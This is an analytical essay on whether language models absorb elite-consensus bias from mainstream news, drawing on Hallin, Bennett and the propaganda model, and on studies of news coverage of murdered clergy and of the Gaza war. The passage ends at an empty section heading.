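# Do language models inherit elite-consensus bias from mainstream news, and how could it be measured?

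## What elite-consensus bias is, and why left-right tests miss it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text, including news. Tests of political bias in these models usually measure whether their answers lean left or right. But a newspaper that treats both main parties fairly can still be biased if it takes for granted whatever they agree on, and a model that learned from such newspapers might have the same bias.

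American policy on El Salvador in the 1980s is a good example of such agreement. The Reagan administration wanted Congress to fund a large war effort there, and for a while members of Congress argued over human rights abuses and the press covered the argument. Then José Napoleón Duarte, a civilian whom both parties could accept, won the 1984 election. The political scientist Lance Bennett (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, describes what followed. Congress reached a "bipartisan consensus", and NBC and most other large news organisations virtually dropped the story, although much about the situation in El Salvador had stayed as it was. The public was a good deal less settled. In a Gallup poll from May 1984, 78 percent of people had heard or read about events in Central America, and 72 percent of that group thought the region was likely to become another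 Vietnam. That is about 56 percent of everyone Gallup asked. (Fear of another Vietnam isn't quite the same thing as opposition to the policy, but it is a long way from consensus.)

When Bennett raised this with Tom Brokaw, then anchor of NBC's evening news, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

### Why the score comes out at zero

Suppose a researcher scores articles about El Salvador sentence by sentence. A claim that only Democrats make gets −1, a claim that only Republicans make gets +1, anything else gets 0, and the article's score is the average. An invented article has ten sentences: two Democratic claims, two Republican claims, and six that repeat what both parties say, for instance that American aid is helping the country towards democracy. Its score is (−2 + 2 + 0) / 10 = 0. If five of those six sentences instead gave evidence that the army's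 abuses have gone on as before, which neither party mentions in this example, the score would still be 0, even though the article would leave a reader with a very different idea of El Salvador.

Counting phrases doesn't fix this. A simple way to weight a phrase is (R − D) / (R + D), where R and D are the rates at which Republican and Democratic politicians use it. If both parties use a phrase 40 times per million words, its weight is (40 − 40) / 80, or zero. If neither party uses it, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the researcher has to drop the phrase. This method therefore treats the language of the consensus as neutral and leaves out language used only by people outside it.

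The problem can be worse when a few members of one party dissent, as they often do. If a handful of Democrats keep objecting to the aid, Democrats might use a critical phrase four times per million words and Republicans once. The phrase's weight is then (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6, so an article that reports the objection scores as left-leaning and one that omits it scores as balanced. A company that trained its chatbot towards a score of zero would be training it to leave the objection out.

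An elite consensus is a position that the leading figures of the main parties, government and large business share, whether or not the public shares it. Elite-consensus bias means treating such a position as neutral fact, or leaving out well-supported challenges to it. The definition specifies "well-supported" because leaders also agree on many things that are true, and a chatbot shouldn't manufacture controversy about them. Partisan slant, by contrast, is a lean towards one of the main parties, or towards left or right.

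Some shared beliefs are factual claims that anyone can check. After the Vietnam War, people across the political spectrum came to believe that television had turned the American public against it. Thayer (1994), in *Media Role in Vietnam War, Pt. 3 of 6*, contrasts that belief with a 1972 study in which 69 percent of frequent viewers of television news had a high regard for the military, against 59 percent of infrequent viewers. This is only a correlation, and perhaps people who admired the military watched more news, but it fits poorly with the popular belief. A chatbot that repeated that belief as settled history would pass any left-right test, because both left and right hold it.

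### Hallin's three spheres

Thayer was drawing on Daniel Hallin's *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), which has given media scholars their standard picture of when reporters try to be balanced. Hallin examined all of the New York Times's Vietnam coverage from 1961 to 1965 and a sample of hundreds of television reports from 1965 to 1973, and interviewed many of the journalists. He argued that the media stayed close to official perspectives throughout the war.

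Hallin's diagram is a small circle inside a larger one. The ring between them is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which covers elections, debates in Congress and other issues that established political actors recognise. The two-party system sets its limits. In this sphere, reporters value objectivity and balance above everything. The inner circle is the sphere of consensus, where they feel no duty to give opposing views and act as "an advocate or celebrant of consensus values", a phrase Thayer quotes from the book. The sphere of deviance, outside the larger circle, contains people and opinions that journalists and mainstream politicians reject. *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009), an essay on the press-criticism blog PressThink, quotes Hallin's description of them as "unworthy of being heard". The Fairness Doctrine, a former American broadcasting rule, obliged stations to air contrasting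 views on public issues, but the regulator added that it did not intend to make time available to Communists.

Balance therefore applies only within the ring, and a left-right test checks how well a text maintains it there. The test doesn't measure what the text takes for granted in the inner circle or leaves outside the outer circle.

The borders are "often fuzzy", in Hallin's words, and they differ between media. When the Johnson administration launched a peace offensive in 1966, newspapers such as the Times mostly reported official statements at face value, in a dry tone, and ran criticism from Congress on the front page. Television correspondents spoke of "our" peace offensive and presented it as a contest of good against evil. Researchers testing whether a model has picked up the news media's view of something will therefore have to specify which news media they mean.

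The range of opinions that news coverage treats as legitimate also changes over time. In 2009, PressThink listed support for single-payer health insurance, in which one public fund pays everyone's medical bills, among the opinions that Americans would probably never find reflected in their news. The essay also noted that a presidential candidate can make an issue legitimate just by talking about it, and Bernie Sanders did roughly that for single-payer in 2016. Two decades of news archives used to train a model would include coverage from before and after that change.

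PressThink argues that journalists learn where the borders of the spheres are from the professional political class in Washington, and then present that group's consensus as the country's own. Its main example is the Iraq war, where it says reporters treated George W. Bush's case for invasion as if it belonged in the sphere of consensus. Daniel Weintraub, a columnist at the Sacramento Bee, liked the account of the spheres but thought the Iraq example fed a flawed conventional wisdom of its own. Hallin also wrote in, with a caution about the essay's more enthusiastic readers. He thought nobody really knew whether opinion on the internet was closer to "real public opinion" than the mainstream media were, and that public opinion can be a greater barrier to free thought than control from above. That seems right, and it means a challenge to elite consensus needs evidence, however popular it is.

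### Bennett's indexing hypothesis

Hallin's spheres describe where the borders of legitimate controversy lie, and Bennett's rule predicts how much they will enclose on a given day. Under this rule, journalists "index" the range of views in news and editorials to the range of views in mainstream government debate. The range in the news widens when officials disagree and narrows when they stop, whatever the public thinks.

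The test case was American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Two coders read the index entries for all 1,860 news articles and 288 editorials and opinion pieces on Nicaragua that the New York Times ran from January 1983 to mid-October 1986. For each entry, they recorded whether anyone voiced an opinion on contra policy, who it was, and which side they took. Of the 889 opinions in the news articles, 604 came from American officials and government bodies and 139 from Americans outside government. Opinion polls came up 30 times over the whole period.

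In the spring of 1986 the White House ran a campaign accusing vulnerable members of the House of being soft on communism, and the House, which had repeatedly voted down military aid, approved it. Opposition from Congress fell from 19 percent to 5 percent of all opinions in the news. Opposition on the paper's opinion pages dropped to the bottom of its earlier range, although three regular columnists kept attacking the policy. Public opposition, which had averaged almost 60 percent, stayed stable. Across the 17 periods into which Bennett divided the story, opposition on the opinion pages correlated with opposition among officials at 0.63 or 0.76, depending on the measure.

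Those correlations are somewhat suspect. The figure for opposition in Congress counts how often the Times reported it, so the comparison is between two parts of one newspaper, without an independent record of what members of Congress said. The higher correlation is also between two shares of all the opinions in the paper, so a burst of White House statements would lower both at once. The collapse in 1986 is more persuasive because the opinion pages changed after a known political event, but it is still one story in one newspaper. The two parties had more or less come to agree about El Salvador, whereas on the contras one side had become afraid to keep up its opposition.

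Bennett's account of the liberal press may be the most useful part of the paper for studying bias in models. The Times had a liberal reputation, and Bennett didn't dispute that many journalists were liberals, but he proposed that "journalistic liberalism expands to fill the space provided by liberal voices in government". If so, a newspaper can have both a partisan slant and an elite-consensus bias, and measuring one tells you little about the other. The hypothesis also suggests looking at military decisions, foreign affairs, trade and macroeconomic policy, where indexing should be most consistent. Indexing should be weaker on questions like abortion, where officials regularly disagree in public, and many left-right questionnaires rely on such questions.

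### Where news could enter a language model

Developers begin with a corpus, a huge collection of text from websites, books, computer code and other sources. News enters it directly as articles and second-hand through encyclopedia entries that cite newspapers and forum threads that argue about them. Developers determine how much of each outlet's text the model is trained on by choosing which sites to collect, which archives to license and which pages to filter out.

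The next stage is pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each guess is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. So if 80 of every 100 passages of some kind treat a claim as settled and 20 dispute it, training pushes the model towards giving these treatments probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The resulting base model retains the minority view, and it can continue either a wire report or a dissident newsletter in the matching style.

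Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with one recognisable manner. People write sample answers, people and other models rate the model's attempts, and further training moves the assistant towards the answers that score well. News can influence this stage through the raters' sense of what a reasonable answer sounds like, and through company guidelines on which sources to trust. Post-training could also turn a majority view into the only view the assistant gives. If the assistant always gave its most likely answer, the 80–20 split would become 100–0. This is only a risk, because a company could instead train its assistant to mention the dispute every time.

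Many assistants also search the web while they answer. The system adds the pages it fetches to the model's input, so news published that morning can shape an answer even though the model wasn't trained on it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who complain that chatbots repeat the mainstream line are usually making three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the news has an elite-consensus bias, that training passes this bias on to models, and that it appears in the answers users get.

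Research on newspapers bears only on the claim about news. Hallin warned, in a passage that Thayer quotes, that nobody can be certain how television's version of the war affected its audience. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's *Manufacturing Consent* traces the slant of American news to five "filters", such as ownership and reliance on official sources. In *Propagandamodellens renessanse*, a Norwegian review of the debate over the book, Allern (2022) notes that it analyses what the media printed and leaves their effect on opinion as an unstated assumption. If the effect of news on human readers is uncertain, we have no reason to take its effect on language models for granted.

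The claim that models inherit elite-consensus bias from mainstream news is causal. Training text also includes court records, academic papers, critical outlets and a great deal of online argument, any of which might dilute the assumptions in news coverage. Or a model might absorb an elite consensus from textbooks and government reports rather than from newspapers. To test the claim, researchers would need to change the news in the training text, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the model's answers change.

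A finished chatbot might lean on official positions because of its pretraining, because its maker told it to defer to government agencies, or because its search tool ranks large outlets first. Its answers alone aren't enough to identify the cause. Users' impressions are even less reliable. In a 1968 survey that Thayer cites, 75 percent of people who favoured the Vietnam War thought Walter Cronkite and the other network anchormen were hawks, while most of those who opposed it thought they were doves. People asked whether a chatbot seems neutral could easily see their own views in it too.

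## The propaganda model and the dispute over its filters

Bennett found that American news follows the debate among officials, even though the country has private newspapers and no censor. *Manufacturing Consent* (Herman and Chomsky, 1988) offers an explanation called the propaganda model. In the first chapter, Herman, an economist, and Chomsky, a linguist, argue that some stories are cheap and safe for a news organisation to publish, while others are expensive or get it into trouble. The book groups the reasons into five "filters" and argues that news useful to government and big business passes through them easily, while dissent mostly doesn't.

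### The five filters

In 1837 a publisher could set up a profitable national weekly in Britain for under £1,000, whereas the Sunday Express, launched in 1918, spent more than £2 million before it broke even. As costs rose, ownership of large news organisations passed to rich people and big companies. Herman and Chomsky counted 24 companies in the top tier of American media in the 1980s. One of these companies, NBC, was owned by General Electric, which had large weapons and nuclear power businesses. The 95 outside directors at ten of the 24 companies also held seats at 36 banks and 255 other companies. Owners and boards can influence coverage without editing articles, because they set the company's aims and choose its top managers. The resulting text can be expected to take the existing economic order for granted and rarely examine interests that media owners share with other big firms.

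Advertisers influence the news by choosing which audiences to pay for. A newspaper with plenty of advertising can sell each copy for less than it costs to produce, so a rival without it has to charge more or offer less. The Daily Herald, a left-wing British paper, had 4.7 million readers in its last year, almost twice as many as the Times, the Financial Times and the Guardian combined. But most of these readers were working-class, and advertisers wanted richer ones. The Herald had 8.1 percent of national daily circulation but only 3.5 percent of net advertising revenue, and it disappeared in the 1960s. Advertisers and sponsors can also withdraw funding over particular programmes. The conglomerate Gulf + Western stopped funding WNET, a public television station, in 1985 after the station showed a documentary critical of multinational companies in the Third World. This filter should reduce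 both criticism of corporations in the news and the number of publications willing to print it.

Sourcing is the filter that reporters deal with every day, because they need a steady supply of stories, and government departments and large companies provide one free. Around 1980 the US Air Force reported issuing 45,000 news releases from its headquarters and units. Two organisations that regularly challenged the Pentagon, the Quakers' American Friends Service Committee and the National Council of Churches, issued about 300 a year between them, or one for every 150 from the Air Force. Official statements also save money on checking, since a reporter can presume they are accurate, while an accusation from a critic needs research and invites complaints. News text should therefore contain many official quotations, official claims stated as fact, and experts from the same circles. Herman and Chomsky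 looked at a year of guests who discussed terrorism and defence on the *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour*, a public television programme. Of the guests who were not journalists, 54 percent were current or former government officials.

Flak is the book's word for the complaints, lawsuits, boycotts and threats that follow unwelcome coverage. Damaging flak requires money or political office. General William Westmoreland, the former American commander in Vietnam, brought a $120 million libel suit against CBS with backing from a privately funded legal foundation. Accuracy in Media, a group that attacks the press for left-wing bias, raised its annual income from $5,000 in 1971 to $1.5 million in the early 1980s, mainly from large corporations and wealthy heirs. An editor who has been through one of these fights may soften or drop the next similar story, so flak should leave cautious wording and gaps in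 coverage.

The fifth filter, anti-communism, doesn't belong to any one group. Many politicians and journalists believed in it, and others feared being accused of softness on communism. It should lead news coverage to divide the world into friends and enemies and to accept weaker evidence for accusations against the enemies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Herman added faith in markets to this filter in *The Propaganda Model Revisited*, a 1996 essay in Monthly Review. Interviewed for Mullen's (2009) *The Propaganda Model after 20 Years*, Herman and Chomsky said that the war on terror had supplied a replacement enemy. Pedro's (2011) *The Propaganda Model in the Early 21st Century Part I* calls the filter "convergence in the dominant ideology" and divides it into an enemy, a flattering picture of one's own side, and broader values and stereotypes. According to Pedro, Herman and Chomsky argued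 in the introduction to the book's 2002 edition that the filters had developed further since 1988, and they applied the theory to domestic subjects such as health insurance and workers' rights.

None of this requires a conspiracy, or even a dishonest journalist. Suppose an American editor in the early 1980s is considering a series on Turkey, where a military government is torturing prisoners and attacking trade unions. Washington supports that government, so the newspaper would have to find and check other sources at its own expense. Conservative pressure groups would probably complain, and advertisers might wonder why the paper was on a crusade. Each of these is a sensible reason to run something else. Poland's crackdown on the Solidarity union at about the same time came with none of these costs, because American officials were eager to talk about it. (Herman and Chomsky built their main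 evidence from contrasts like this one, between "worthy" and "unworthy" victims.)

Herman called the question of intent an "unmeasurable red herring". Some journalists believe the official line and others may know it is false, but their articles mislead in the same way. Under the theory, deliberate coordination sometimes happens, for instance when a government asks for it, but it is the exception.

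### Mullen's three hypotheses

Mullen (2008), a political scientist who supports the theory, divides it into three hypotheses in *Twenty Years at the Margins*. The evidence for them is very uneven.

According to the propaganda model's first hypothesis, the media serve elite interests effectively when the leaders of government, business and the media agree. When they disagree, the coverage reflects the split and leaves room for dissent. Herman and Chomsky told Mullen that agreement is most likely over military action abroad, free trade and the power of organised labour. Herman's domestic example was the North American Free Trade Agreement of the early 1990s. He said polls consistently showed that most of the public opposed it, while business and political leaders supported it and newspaper columnists sided with them. Meg Greenfield, who edited the Washington Post's opinion pages, said that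 when columnists of the left, right and middle all agreed, it would be wrong to create "an artificial balance where none exists". A test for left-right bias would also have found no problem with the columns. But many economists supported the agreement too, so some of this unanimity may have come from expert opinion about trade rather than from the filters.

The second hypothesis is that the five filters cause the pattern. This is a much stronger claim, and most of the dispute is about it.

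The third hypothesis is that universities and the media will ignore or marginalise the theory itself. Mullen's *Twenty Years On* (2010) tested this and found the theory largely absent from media studies. Pedro reports that 2.6 percent of the articles examined mentioned it. That proves little unless we know how often articles mention any particular theory. Bennett's indexing hypothesis offers a fairer comparison because it makes overlapping predictions, and Pedro cites work by Herring and Robinson finding that American scholars received it better. But Bennett was a political scientist writing in a communication journal, and scholars may simply have disliked Herman and Chomsky for attacking the field as outsiders. Interest in the propaganda model has also grown since the early 2000s, which Pedro admits is somewhat surprising if the third hypothesis is right.

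### Can anyone see the filters at work?

In *The Propaganda Model and Black Boxes?*, Klaehn, Godler and colleagues debate whether researchers need to observe the filters in operation. All seven participants are sympathetic to the theory. The "black box" is the newsroom, because researchers can read its output but rarely see the decisions made inside it.

Mullen called the second hypothesis potentially the theory's Achilles' heel. Researchers can study sourcing and ideology through content analysis, by counting who gets quoted or examining what an article assumes, but they can't study ownership, advertising and flak this way. An article that leaves out a company's misconduct looks the same whether the owner disliked the subject, an advertiser threatened to leave, a lawyer sent a letter or the reporter never heard about it. Mullen wanted studies of journalists and editors at work to fill this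 gap, which he said journal reviewers had cited when rejecting his papers or demanding major revisions.

Yigal Godler, a journalism scholar, replied that science routinely explains what people can see by things they can't, such as gravity, atoms or dark matter. The filters ought to be easier to accept than dark matter, because nobody disputes that newspapers seek profits, sell advertising and rely on officials. Godler thinks the demand for newsroom evidence is mostly an excuse to dismiss conclusions that scholars dislike. His example is Marsha Coleman, a doctoral student who interviewed a journalist and an editor about how editorial pressure had taken the journalist off the story of the killing of the South African activist Steve Biko. Godler says pressure from Coleman's faculty then led to the removal of the interviews from the dissertation.

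Godler is right that a cause doesn't have to be visible, but the comparison with physics supports Mullen more than Godler acknowledges. Astronomers believe in dark matter because it explains several different observations, including how galaxies rotate and how clusters of galaxies bend light. The five filters mostly predict the same thing, coverage that suits the powerful. And the fact that newspapers have owners doesn't show that ownership caused them to leave out a particular story.

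The effects of corporate ownership and advertising are hard to separate if every newspaper in the country has both. Suppose a newspaper's deference to officials is a + b, where a is the contribution of corporate ownership and b the contribution of advertising. If every newspaper scores 10, a could be 9 and b could be 1, or the reverse, and reading more articles won't show which. Now suppose one corporate-owned newspaper is funded entirely by subscriptions and scores 7. If it is otherwise like the rest, a is 7 and b is 3.

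Tom Mills, a sociologist in the same debate, recommended this kind of comparison, between outlets with different owners or sources of revenue, along with archival research on the state's role in sourcing and flak. Pedro, another participant, suggested counting favourable and critical stories about a newspaper's main advertisers. Both proposals use text but also need facts from outside it, such as who owned the paper and who advertised in it.

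Newsroom research is limited because, as Mullen conceded, journalists may defend their independence untruthfully or may have absorbed elite views so thoroughly that they feel no pressure. A lack of reported interference therefore doesn't prove that a newsroom is independent. In support of the theory, Florian Zollmann cited the sociologist Herbert Gans, who spent long periods observing American newsrooms and concluded that "systemic mechanisms that keep out some news" restrain journalists. Gans's finding makes institutional pressure more believable in general, but it doesn't show how much each filter contributes.

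Mullen may also concede too much about ideology. A researcher who infers a newspaper's ideology from its coverage, and then uses that ideology to explain the coverage, is reasoning in a circle. To treat ideology as a cause, the researcher would need separate evidence of what the journalists believed, perhaps from a survey or their private letters.

### Determinism, professionalism and conflict

The sociologist Philip Schlesinger, in a 1989 review, found the case studies telling but complained of "a highly deterministic vision of how the media operate", with no weights for the five filters. Herman replied in Monthly Review that every model is deterministic to some degree, and that the critics had neither shown where this led to errors nor offered a better model. Pedro (2011), in *The Propaganda Model in the Early 21st Century Part II*, suggests treating it as a probabilistic model that is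 usually right, depending on elite interests and local conditions. That seems sensible, but it makes the missing weights a bigger problem, since probabilistic predictions are hard to check without stated probabilities. Pedro credits the theory with a high rate of accuracy in the available studies, but these are studies of chosen cases, so we can't infer from them how accurate the theory would be for a random week of news.

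Hallin objected that the theory neglects journalists' professional standards. Herman replied by citing Hallin's own research on Central America, in which Hallin had found that the framing of television coverage almost entirely followed policy and elite debate in Washington. In Herman's view, professionalism is partly how the sourcing filter works, because reporters learn from it that official sources are the credible ones.

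Herman is more convincing in this argument about what the coverage looked like, but not clearly about why it looked that way. If reporters defer to officials because they have learned that this is what objectivity means, a newsroom with neither shareholders nor advertisers would defer to them too. Pedro says that the propaganda model doesn't apply to public broadcasters, but cites studies in which the BBC serves elites under similar constraints. If those studies are right, corporate ownership and advertising might matter less than the 1988 book suggests, although public broadcasters have to worry about the government instead. Pedro also cites an international comparison in which public service television gave more attention to public affairs and foreign news than commercial television did. So funding probably makes some difference, but more foreign news can still repeat the foreign ministry's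 assumptions.

Other critics say that the theory leaves out real conflict in the press. Colin Sparks, who is broadly sympathetic to it, points out that capitalists disagree with one another, newspapers with working-class readers have to address their concerns, and journalists who depend on a source may still refuse to do what it wants. Herman and Chomsky accept that local papers have sometimes backed local strikes, and that splits among elites and well-organised campaigns can open up coverage. But their model includes none of these counter-forces, which Pedro considers its biggest gap. Herman saw no reason for a theory of elite power to put the limits on that power first. For a study of language models, however, the counter-forces matter a good deal, because the articles they make possible also end up in the training text.

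I have left the most awkward objection until last.

One dispute over the propaganda model is whether it can be falsified. Mullen's first hypothesis predicts obedient coverage when elites agree and more open coverage when they split. But Herman and Chomsky told Mullen that elites had split over Vietnam and later over Iraq, that the media had kept supporting both wars, and that the model "can do very well even without a firm elite consensus". The theory therefore fits both open and obedient coverage when elites are divided. This looks very much like a case of the theory explaining opposite outcomes, which Godler says critics have never shown.

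Critical coverage of a united elite would still count against the theory, if researchers can tell when an elite is united. Herman and Chomsky said they had "several observations, but no rules" about that. They also argued that the quarrel over Iraq was about tactics, and that both sides presupposed America's right to use force. This is a good point about the Iraq debate, but it lets a defender of the theory respond to any real disagreement in the press by looking for a deeper assumption that all sides share. Researchers can prevent this by writing down the supposed consensus, and whose agreement counts, before they read any coverage.

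### What the theory predicts for a language model

The closing pages of Herman and Chomsky's chapter give a fairly specific list of things to look for in a language model if training passes on the patterns in news.

If the propaganda model is right and language models inherit the bias it describes, a language model trained largely on American news should rely on official sources when answering questions about abuses by the United States or its allies, and repeat their account with little scrutiny. For similar abuses by an enemy, it should draw on refugees and dissidents. Its answers should presuppose that American leaders want peace and democracy, without presupposing the same of enemy leaders. They should describe an enemy's conduct as villainy but mention similar conduct by the United States or its allies only as background. They should also include more about which high officials were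 responsible when those officials are foreign enemies.

These differences should be large on war, trade and labour, where elites tend to agree, and smaller on gun control, school prayer and abortion, where Herman expected more varied coverage. This variation helps to separate the theory from a simpler explanation, because a language model that deferred to officials equally on every subject might just have learned to be cautious.

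Omissions are harder to detect than loaded wording. Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 passages about a war mention a well-documented massacre. A language model that has learned these frequencies will seldom mention the massacre unprompted but may describe it accurately when a user asks about it by name. An effect of the filters could therefore appear as a gap between what the model mentions unprompted and what it can explain on request, which a test made up only of direct questions would miss.

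Ownership and advertising may also affect language models less than human readers, because they work partly by limiting how many people a critical outlet reaches. Pedro cites a 2003 survey in which only 8 percent of respondents visited alternative websites for news and opinion about the Iraq war. In pretraining, a source's weight depends on how much of its text is used, not on how many people read it. If a developer collects a million words from a newsletter with 5,000 subscribers and a million from a national daily, and uses each once, the two have the same weight. Training on a broad collection of websites could therefore undo some of the filtering, though it can't include articles that nobody wrote or newspapers that nobody could afford to start.

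All five filters could leave traces in the training text, but most of the causes need evidence from elsewhere:

| Filter | Possible trace in the text | Evidence needed to identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Little scrutiny of interests that owners share with other firms | Ownership records, and coverage before and after a sale |
| Advertising | Little criticism of major advertisers | Advertising revenue by company and date |
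| Sourcing | Many official quotations and unchallenged official claims | Often visible in the text; press releases can reveal unattributed copying |
| Flak | Softened claims and missing follow-up stories | Complaints, legal letters and earlier drafts |
| Dominant ideology | Different premises and standards of proof for allies and enemies | Separate evidence of what journalists believed |

Even the sourcing trace is weak evidence of what kind of media system produced it. Herman and Chomsky told Mullen that any media serving an elite, including the press under Stalin, will adapt to official sources and flak. A language model that repeats official claims could have learned to do so from a censored press as easily as from commercial newspapers. It could also have learned this after pretraining, since AI companies also have owners, customers and powerful critics.

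## Studies of newspapers: do sources, owners and advertisers shape coverage?

A language model can't inherit a bias that the news doesn't have, so we first need to check the news. Herman and Chomsky's best-known evidence is a count of articles about murdered clergy. In October 1984, officers of the Polish secret police kidnapped and killed Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest who supported the Solidarity union. Herman and Chomsky compared the New York Times's coverage of his murder with its coverage of 100 church people murdered in Latin America, mostly in countries that Washington supported. They call Popiełuszko a "worthy" victim, because his murder reflected badly on an enemy of the United States, and the Latin American victims "unworthy".

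| Victims | Articles | Column inches | Front-page articles | Editorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerzy Popiełuszko, Poland, 1984 | 78 | 1,183 | 10 | 3 |
| 72 church people, Latin America, 1964–78 | 8 | 117.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 23 church people, Guatemala, 1980–85 | 7 | 66.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Archbishop Óscar Romero, El Salvador, 1980 | 16 | 219 | 4 | 0 |
| Four American churchwomen, El Salvador, 1980 | 26 | 201.5 | 3 | 0 |

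The 100 Latin American victims got 57 articles in total, or 0.57 each, so Popiełuszko got 137 times as many as the average victim in that group. This ratio is a bit misleading because it depends heavily on the 72 people in the second row, who died over 15 years in several countries and were mostly unknown to American readers. Romero, whom a gunman shot during Mass, is a much closer match. Both men were famous churchmen who had defied their governments, and Romero was the more senior. Popiełuszko got about five times as many articles as Romero and 5.4 times as many column inches.

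Five to one is still a big gap, but politics isn't the only possible reason. Poland put the priest's killers on trial within months, which gave foreign correspondents weeks of testimony to report, while no criminal court convicted anyone of killing Romero. Nationality mattered too. The Times ran 6.5 articles for each of the American churchwomen and about one for every nine of the 72 people in the second row. But the Polish priest alone got three times as many articles as all four women together. This is probably the most telling comparison in the table, because sympathy for fellow Americans can't explain it.

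Herman and Chomsky also already believed the theory when they chose the cases. A sceptic could look for a counterexample, such as a priest killed by an American ally whose death the Times covered at length. Researchers could settle the question by fixing a selection rule in advance, such as including every killing of clergy by security forces in a given decade, and counting the coverage of all of them. They could also use matched cases chosen this way to test language models.

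### Israel and Gaza

A count that covers a whole war leaves researchers less room to pick convenient cases. In *Media Coverage of War Victims*, AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass (2025) analysed 14,280 articles about Israel and Gaza that the New York Times, CNN, the BBC and Al Jazeera English published in the year after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They used a language model to find passages about civilians suffering and to classify each passage by which side the civilians were on, what had happened to them, and whether it told one person's story or described a group.

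In the three Western outlets, 47 percent of the individual stories about children concerned Israeli children, who made up less than 1 percent of the children killed (38, compared with about 14,000 Palestinians). The share was 51 percent in the Times, 44 percent at the BBC, 43 percent at CNN and 9 percent at Al Jazeera. The death toll isn't an exact comparison, because these stories also cover captivity, displacement and other hardships, but counting displaced or hungry children would widen the mismatch.

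For each story about Israelis of all ages killed or injured, the Western outlets ran roughly one about Palestinians, and Al Jazeera ran roughly eight. About 20 Palestinians were killed or injured for each Israeli. For deaths alone, the totals that AlShebli and colleagues cite give a ratio of about 35 to 1.

We should not expect coverage to match casualties exactly, and AlShebli and colleagues call their own benchmark crude. A massacre on a single morning attracts more attention than the same number of deaths over a month, and the hostages kept 7 October in the news for a year. In the Western outlets, 92 percent of stories about Israeli casualties were about that day. AlShebli and colleagues found that these outlets returned to it most often when Palestinian deaths were peaking, with a correlation of 0.8. But Palestinian deaths were highest in the first months of the war, when the attack was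 also most recent, so the correlation may be weak evidence of how editors responded to those deaths.

To allow for some of this, AlShebli and colleagues built a model of how often each outlet would cite casualty numbers for each side if it followed the weekly United Nations figures. The model gives extra weight to sudden jumps in casualties. It also assumes that attention to Palestinian casualties falls to 60 percent of its previous level each week and attention to Israeli casualties to 80 percent, which is generous to coverage of 7 October. If the model predicts that 90 percent of an outlet's casualty numbers in some week should be about Palestinians and the true figure is 60 percent, the gap is 30 points. The BBC's average gap was about 31 points and Al Jazeera's was 13, so even Al Jazeera gave Israeli casualties more than their predicted share. (One formula in the paper multiplies by an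 outlet's actual mentions where casualties seem to belong. If that isn't a misprint, the baseline partly contains the coverage it is supposed to judge.)

Coverage can differ in how often it tells individuals' stories, as well as in how much space it gives each side. The Times told one individual's story for every six references to Israelis as a group, and one for every twelve references to Palestinians as a group. The odds that a passage was about an individual were lower for Palestinians than for Israelis, by 41 percent in the Times, 29 percent at CNN and 15 percent at the BBC. The very high death toll could explain some of this difference, because newspapers report thousands of deaths as totals. But Al Jazeera covered the same death toll, and its difference was not statistically significant.

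The outlets also treated Israeli and Palestinian casualty figures differently. The BBC named a source for 17 percent of its figures for Israeli victims and about three times as often for Palestinian ones. It attached doubting language, such as "reportedly" or "Hamas-run health ministry", to 951 figures, 98 percent of them Palestinian. AlShebli and colleagues found no phrase in any outlet that questioned an Israeli source, although Israeli officials also revised their count for up to six months. Part of this difference has an innocent explanation, because the Israeli toll soon settled while the Palestinian toll changed daily and needed a fresh attribution each time. That doesn't explain why the attribution so often included a reminder that Hamas ran the ministry.

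Limited access to Gaza might explain some of the missing Palestinian stories. Israel let foreign reporters in only on visits under military control, and the army reviewed their material before publication. Reporters could easily reach the families of Israeli hostages, but Western outlets had to rely on local journalists for almost everything in Gaza, where Al Jazeera had its own staff.

AlShebli and colleagues repeated their main measurements on the Gaza wars of 2008, 2012 and 2014, in which Palestinians were over 90 percent of the casualties. Western outlets already gave Israeli casualties disproportionate space, though less so than in 2023, and they individualised Israeli victims more clearly in 2014 and 2023 than in 2008 and 2012. Foreign reporters worked inside Gaza in 2014, so the later restrictions can't fully explain the pattern. Doubting phrases were rare before 2023, even though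 Hamas already ran the health ministry, so its control of the ministry can't explain why they became more common. Perhaps editors became more careful after the criticism of early reports on the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in October 2023. That would be flak, but nobody has tested this explanation here.

In an experiment by the same team, American and British participants played journalists covering an invented war that had killed 10 civilians in the stronger country and 40 in the weaker one. Each chose 10 victims to write about, so a random choice would include two from the stronger country on average. Participants playing the stronger country's journalists chose an average of 3.7 victims from that country, those playing the weaker country's journalists chose 1.8, and those playing journalists at an independent outlet fell in between. People who identified more with the stronger country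 chose more of its victims, but belief in journalistic norms did not predict participants' choices. This is good evidence that taking a side can also skew coverage, even with no owner, advertiser or official involved. It is weaker evidence about professional editors, who work with colleagues and house rules.

Kaur and Arora (2025), in *Beyond the Battlefield*, studied about 22,000 articles from October 2023 to February 2024. American and British outlets framed the war in very similar ways, mostly as a matter of politics, public opinion, crime and security. They differed from Middle Eastern outlets over who the assailants and victims were. The American group ran from NPR to Breitbart and the British group from the Guardian to the Daily Mail, so each national average combines left-wing and right-wing outlets. But the Middle Eastern group included Syria's state news agency, which is not independent,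 and Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera. Both comparisons are therefore better evidence that coverage varies with where an outlet is based than of which coverage is right.

Neither team compared the coverage with what politicians said week by week. The pattern fits an elite consensus, since the leaders of the main American and British parties supported Israel when the war began, but it also fits sympathy among journalists or readers. Both teams also used language models to code the coverage. If those models share the bias of the news, they could misjudge what counts as sympathetic or doubtful.

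### How much news comes from officials?

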